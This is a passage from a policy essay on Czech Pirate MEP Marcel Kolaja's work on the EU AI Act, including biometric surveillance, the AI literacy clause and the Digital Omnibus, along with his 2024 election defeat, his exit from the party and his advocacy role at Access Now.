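The AI literacy clause has the widest reach in the opinion. CULT proposed a new Article 4b requiring companies and other users of AI to ensure their staff understand it well enough. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law blog, shows that it was still Article 4b in the text agreed with the governments. The clause later became Article 4 and kept much of CULT's wording, including the instruction to consider employees' "technical knowledge, experience, education and training".

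The negotiators dropped the duty on the EU and national governments to promote AI literacy, and added that organisations need only act "to their best extent". The clause applies to ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, but the Act sets no specific fine for ignoring it. Kolaja did not mention the clause in his statements on the final votes.

### From Parliament's ban to the final votes

Kolaja's amendments on biometric identification rejected any distinction between live and recorded footage. They called identification from recordings a "surveillance time machine" because police could use old footage to reconstruct where people had been and whom they had met.

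A ban on AI surveillance in public had little chance without the liberal Renew group. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reports that Renew joined the Greens and the Socialists in supporting a ban. Dragoș Tudorache, the Renew member who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, had opposed it earlier the same year. His change of mind probably affected the result more than any of Kolaja's amendments.

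In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position would have banned all live biometric identification in public places, a provision that the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis says passed by 335 votes to 235. It would still have let police use biometric identification on recorded footage to investigate serious crimes, with a judge's permission, so even then Kolaja had not won everything he wanted. Members also rejected a ban on software that monitors behaviour in public, by 306 votes to 277. Kolaja nevertheless praised the position for its bans on emotion recognition and social scoring.

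National governments wanted to keep live identification available to the police. During the trilogue, Parliament's negotiators considered allowing limited use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The December 2023 deal was a similar trade.

The two responsible committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Kolaja said that day that governments had managed to "cripple" the Act and that the Pirates could not vote for it. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Pirates had announced beforehand that they would vote against it, but only the roll call can confirm how Kolaja voted.

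In a statement published with that announcement by Patrick Breyer, Kolaja said that AI clearly needed rules and that he was glad of the Act's rules on e-proctoring. But he said the Act "explicitly legalises" biometric cameras when it should have banned them.

### Does the Act legalise biometric surveillance?

Article 5 forbids police to use live biometric identification in public places except for three purposes. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life; and to find suspects in 16 categories of serious crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

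Even then, police may search only for particular people. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start at once and apply for permission within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the practice, and it may set stricter rules or not allow the practice at all.

So "explicitly legalises" is wrong on a strict reading, because the Act doesn't give any police force permission to scan faces. Kolaja was also wrong to say that national governments had inserted the section. The Commission's proposal already contained the three exceptions, with twice as many categories of crime as the final Act and a threshold of three years instead of four. Parliament removed the exceptions, and the governments restored a narrower version of them.

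His other description, that the Act "de facto creates a legal framework" for such cameras, is much stronger. Parliament's version would have stopped a government from using live identification, whereas EU law now provides a list of accepted purposes and a procedure for it. The conditions limit whom police may look for, but the cameras still have to scan everyone in a crowd to find one suspect.

As with message scanning, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand and 100,000 people walk past, it will produce about 100 false alarms, whether or not the suspect is there. Parliament had made the same general point in its 2021 resolution.

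Defenders of the deal thought a complete ban had too many drawbacks. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the criminal-law journal eucrim, calls Parliament's approach to policing flawed and points out that terrorists and criminals misuse AI as well. The strongest case for the exceptions is probably the search for an abducted child or an armed attacker on the run, when time is short and the cameras are already in place. Amnesty International acknowledged the argument that the deal allows only limited use, but called the outcome a "devastating precedent".

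In reply to the security argument, Breyer said that live identification had never prevented a terrorist attack. Even if he is right, that addresses only one of the three purposes. He also warned that police could keep any public space under permanent surveillance, because more than 6,000 people were wanted for the offences on the list. The Act requires each permission to be limited in time and place, so a careful court should refuse such requests. Kolaja worried, with Hungary in mind, that some courts would not be careful or free to refuse. The Commission's guidelines on the bans offer little protection against that because, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes, they are not binding.

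The Pirates' criticism is most convincing on recorded footage. Police normally need permission to search recordings for a suspect, but they can apply up to 48 hours after they start, and an administrative authority may grant it. They need no permission for a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act sets no minimum level of seriousness for the crime, so Breyer was right that police could use the technology for petty offences. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* warns that police could identify protesters from recordings even without suspecting a crime. The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, but minor damage at a demonstration, such as a broken window, might count as a link.

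Rejecting the Act would not have banned any of this, because existing data-protection law lets police process biometric data when it is strictly necessary and national law permits it. Kolaja's opposition makes sense if he expected a defeat to produce a better deal, or if he thought an EU list of acceptable uses would encourage governments to buy the cameras. But the Act added conditions for countries that already wanted the cameras.

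### The risks he talked about

Kolaja (2021), in *Artificial intelligence determines our lives*, wrote about AI systems already in use rather than the popular image of AI as the Terminator. His main concern was surveillance. He pointed to China's persecution of people for their politics or religion, to facial recognition at Prague airport, and to the Czech police's interest in using it in the metro. He also worried about discrimination, recommendation systems that promote conspiracy theories, and technology that was becoming harder to understand as it advanced. He wanted victims of AI abuse to receive compensation.

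In nearly all his examples, a government, company or school misuses AI or trusts a faulty result. He did not discuss systems that might escape human control. In 2020 he wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but he mentioned them only as an item on a list.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, became a major point of dispute in the AI Act negotiations in 2023, and the final law has a chapter on them. Kolaja did not mention them in his statements on the votes of June 2023, February 2024 and March 2024. CULT had adopted its opinion five months before ChatGPT appeared. Its most relevant proposal asked for labels on AI-generated text, as well as images and sound, that could pass as authentic.

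## The end of his term, his break with the party and Access Now

Kolaja lost his seat three months after Parliament passed the AI Act. He headed the Czech Pirate list in June 2024, as he had in 2019, but the party won only one seat, and its voters chose Markéta Gregorová, second on the list, to fill it. His term as an MEP and Quaestor ended on 15 July 2024. He left the party that November, and by February 2025 he was working for Access Now.

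### The 2024 European election

All three Czech Pirate MEPs wanted to lead the list when the party opened its selection in May 2023. So did Mikuláš Ferjenčík, a former national MP whose backers included the foreign minister, Jan Lipavský, and a former mayor of Prague, Zdeněk Hřib. Kolaja objected that the leader should be a respected politician.

The members sided with Kolaja that September. They ranked Gregorová second, the regional politician Zuzana Klusová third and Mikuláš Peksa fourth, according to European Pirates' *EU elections 2024* (2023). Kolaja predicted that the party would "secure more seats than we have in the past", which meant at least four. By the start of the campaign the official target was three or four. Two polls in late May put the Pirates at 9.4 and 12.1 per cent, enough for two or three seats.

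The Pirates won 6.20 per cent of the vote and one of the 21 Czech seats, according to the Czech Statistical Office's *Czechia has chosen new Members of the European Parliament* (2024). Turnout rose to 36.45 per cent, yet the party's vote fell from 330,844 in 2019 to 184,091. So the party missed out on the new voters and also lost a large part of its earlier support.

The Pirate Party needed roughly 36,000 more votes for a second seat, which might have gone to Kolaja. The Czech system divides each party's vote by one, two, three and so on, and awards the seats to the highest results. The last seat went to SPOLU, an alliance of three governing parties, with a result of about 110,200, while half the Pirate vote was about 92,000.

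The Pirates had only one seat, and who took it depended on whether any candidate passed the five per cent threshold for preferential votes, which no Pirate had reached in 2019. According to the Czech Statistical Office, if several candidates pass it, the one with the most preferential votes comes first. Gregorová had come close in 2019, with 14,158 votes, or 4.27 per cent, slightly behind Kolaja, according to the office's figures.

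In 2024 Gregorová received 23,388 preferential votes, about 12.7 per cent of the party's total. She had gained more than 9,000 since the previous election, while the party had lost almost half its voters. Kolaja would have kept his seat if no candidate had passed the threshold for preferential votes, so voters overturned the order party members had chosen nine months earlier. Gregorová had stood for party chair that January, which may have made her better known, but the count cannot show why people preferred her.

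She was the only Pirate from any country in the new Parliament. She stayed on the trade committee and joined the committees on industry and civil liberties, where Peksa and Patrick Breyer had sat. That let her take over much of Breyer's work, including his work on message scanning. She did not choose IMCO, where Kolaja had negotiated the Digital Markets Act.

### Party vice-chair and departure

Kolaja had also been the party's first vice-chair, under Ivan Bartoš, from 8 January 2022 to 13 January 2024. He took the post a few weeks after the Pirates entered a coalition government led by Petr Fiala. The party had run in the 2021 parliamentary election on a joint list with STAN, a party rooted in local government. The list won 37 seats, but preferential votes left the Pirates with only four.

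Joining the government from such a weak position was risky. Rovenský (2024), in *Pirates on the New Wave*, argues that by doing so the Pirates lost their character as a protest party and became part of the establishment they had attacked. Rovenský is also a media adviser to the chairman of ANO, the Pirates' old opponent, so his judgements of the Pirates call for some caution. But some Pirates were uneasy too. Gregorová stood for chair in January 2024 as the candidate of members who wanted to leave the government, and lost to Bartoš by 300 votes to 556. Kolaja's time as first vice-chair ended the same day.

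The European result was the first of several defeats in 2024. Bartoš and the rest of the leadership resigned in September after heavy losses in regional and Senate elections. Fiala then dismissed Bartoš as a minister, and party members voted to take the party into opposition. On 9 November they elected Hřib as chair over Lukáš Wagenknecht, a former senator, by 454 votes to 401.

News of Kolaja's departure came the next day. He gave only a general reason, a difference of views on politics. Several dozen other members also left, including the former vice-chair Jana Michailidu. Rovenský attributes the departures to the change of leadership and a reform of the party's statutes.

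Hřib wanted the Pirates to become the main liberal party of the centre. He planned to put culture wars aside and concentrate on the economy and education, which he thought mattered more to ordinary people. The new statutes centralised decisions and gave the chair more influence over candidate lists. Supporters expected this to help the party react faster. The progressive wing argued that the reform strengthened the leadership at the expense of ordinary members and abandoned the party's commitment to transparency and direct democracy.

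Kolaja had reason to care about that last point, since the members had voted him to the top of the 2024 list when Hřib preferred somebody else, but calling this his motive would be a guess. Opposing Hřib did not require leaving the party, since Gregorová and Peksa were sceptical of the new course and stayed.

Hřib's strategy has since done well at the polls. The party won 18 seats in the 2025 parliamentary election, although Rovenský had warned that it might drop out of the lower house, and Hřib was comfortably re-elected as chair in January 2026. A good election result cannot settle the critics' separate complaint about power inside the party.

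### His work at Access Now

Kolaja is Access Now's policy and advocacy director for Europe. He leads a team of policy experts and directs the organisation's efforts to influence European law on technology and human rights. In 2025, the programme of the open-source conference FOSDEM already listed him in this post, on a panel about a European strategy for digital sovereignty.

The job involves lobbying the institutions he used to belong to. In 2019 he called for more openness about lobbying, and that demand applies to Access Now too, even though it campaigns for a public cause rather than a company's profits. Kolaja met that standard in 2022, when he voluntarily named Access Now among those that had given him input on his CULT opinion. He took the job more than two years later, so the input is weak evidence that the job was a returned favour.

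His staff profile lists statements from a series of campaigns. All are in the name of Access Now or a coalition, and none quotes him, so they show what the organisation has worked on during his time there but not which texts he wrote. He has spoken in his own name about messaging between competing apps, as in his 2026 interview with Competition Wave.

Three of the campaigns concern encryption, which was also at issue in the Pirates' fight against message scanning. In April 2025 Access Now joined a letter urging Sweden to reject a bill on data storage and access to electronic information, because it would force companies to undermine their services' encryption.

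A month later the organisation asked for civil society to have a say in the EU's "technology roadmap", a Commission plan to look for lawful ways for police to access encrypted data. A judge's warrant is of little use to police if only the suspect can read the messages. Campaigners doubt that any technical solution could open a suspect's messages without making other people's less secure. Taking part in the discussion would let them raise that objection before the Commission chose a method.

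The third campaign concerns Canada's Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act. In September 2026 Access Now and other European groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, the other commissioners and MEPs, asking the EU to press Canada to change the bill before the Canadian Senate finished considering it. The groups wanted Canada to drop the requirements for companies to build in a capacity for surveillance and the blanket retention of data, which means storing information about everyone in case the police need it later. The EU has some leverage because it allows personal data to flow freely to Canadian businesses on the basis that Canada protects it adequately.

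The campaign on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, concerned enforcement. When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country where it has its main EU office usually leads the case, even if the complaint comes from elsewhere. Cases can drag on for years while authorities disagree. In May 2025 the EU was close to agreeing a regulation on how the authorities should cooperate, and Access Now demanded changes before the last trilogue so that people could enforce their rights. Kolaja knew the problem from the Digital Markets Act, where the duty on WhatsApp took effect long before anyone could use it.

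### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Access Now also defended the AI Act, which Kolaja had opposed in 2024. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, before most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Commission's main reason was that the preparations were late. The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems only in general terms, and Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that are supposed to turn those requirements into tests a company can carry out. Some countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to lower costs, especially for smaller companies.

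It proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards or other guidance were ready. For uses such as recruitment, policing and education, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Those uses include e-proctoring, so the protections Kolaja had counted as a success could come up to 16 months later than planned.

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. Both institutions then had to approve it, and it had to take effect before 2 August to stop the original date from applying.

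Access Now wanted them to vote it down. It and other groups, including EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, said in a joint statement published by Amnesty International that the proposal "should never have been put forward" and that the agreed text weakened the Act. They also argued that an omnibus presented as simplification rewards industry lobbying and makes it normal to reopen protections for fundamental rights that took years to negotiate. The statement does not quote Kolaja, but it is consistent with his position in 2024, when he opposed the Act because he thought it too weak.

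There is still a good case for more time on the high-risk rules. Without it, a small company that makes exam software would have to guess what data counts as suitable, and might pay for the same work again when the standard appeared. Students would gain little from a declaration of compliance that nobody knew how to check.

But the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Delaying the rules therefore lets more software enter the market under the exemption, and some students could face it long after the new start date has passed.

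The AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025 and does not depend on the late standards, so their delay does not justify changing it. For this change, the Commission argued that a single duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. It proposed replacing the companies' obligation with one requiring the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. This reversed the choice of the original Act's negotiators, who had kept the part of CULT's clause that applied to companies and dropped the part that applied to governments.

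The duty was mild, so removing it would save companies little, though keeping it would not guarantee that their staff understood the systems they used. But it put the responsibility on the employer that chooses the software. A school that buys exam-monitoring software is better placed than a ministry to make sure that the teacher reading its alerts knows how often they are wrong.
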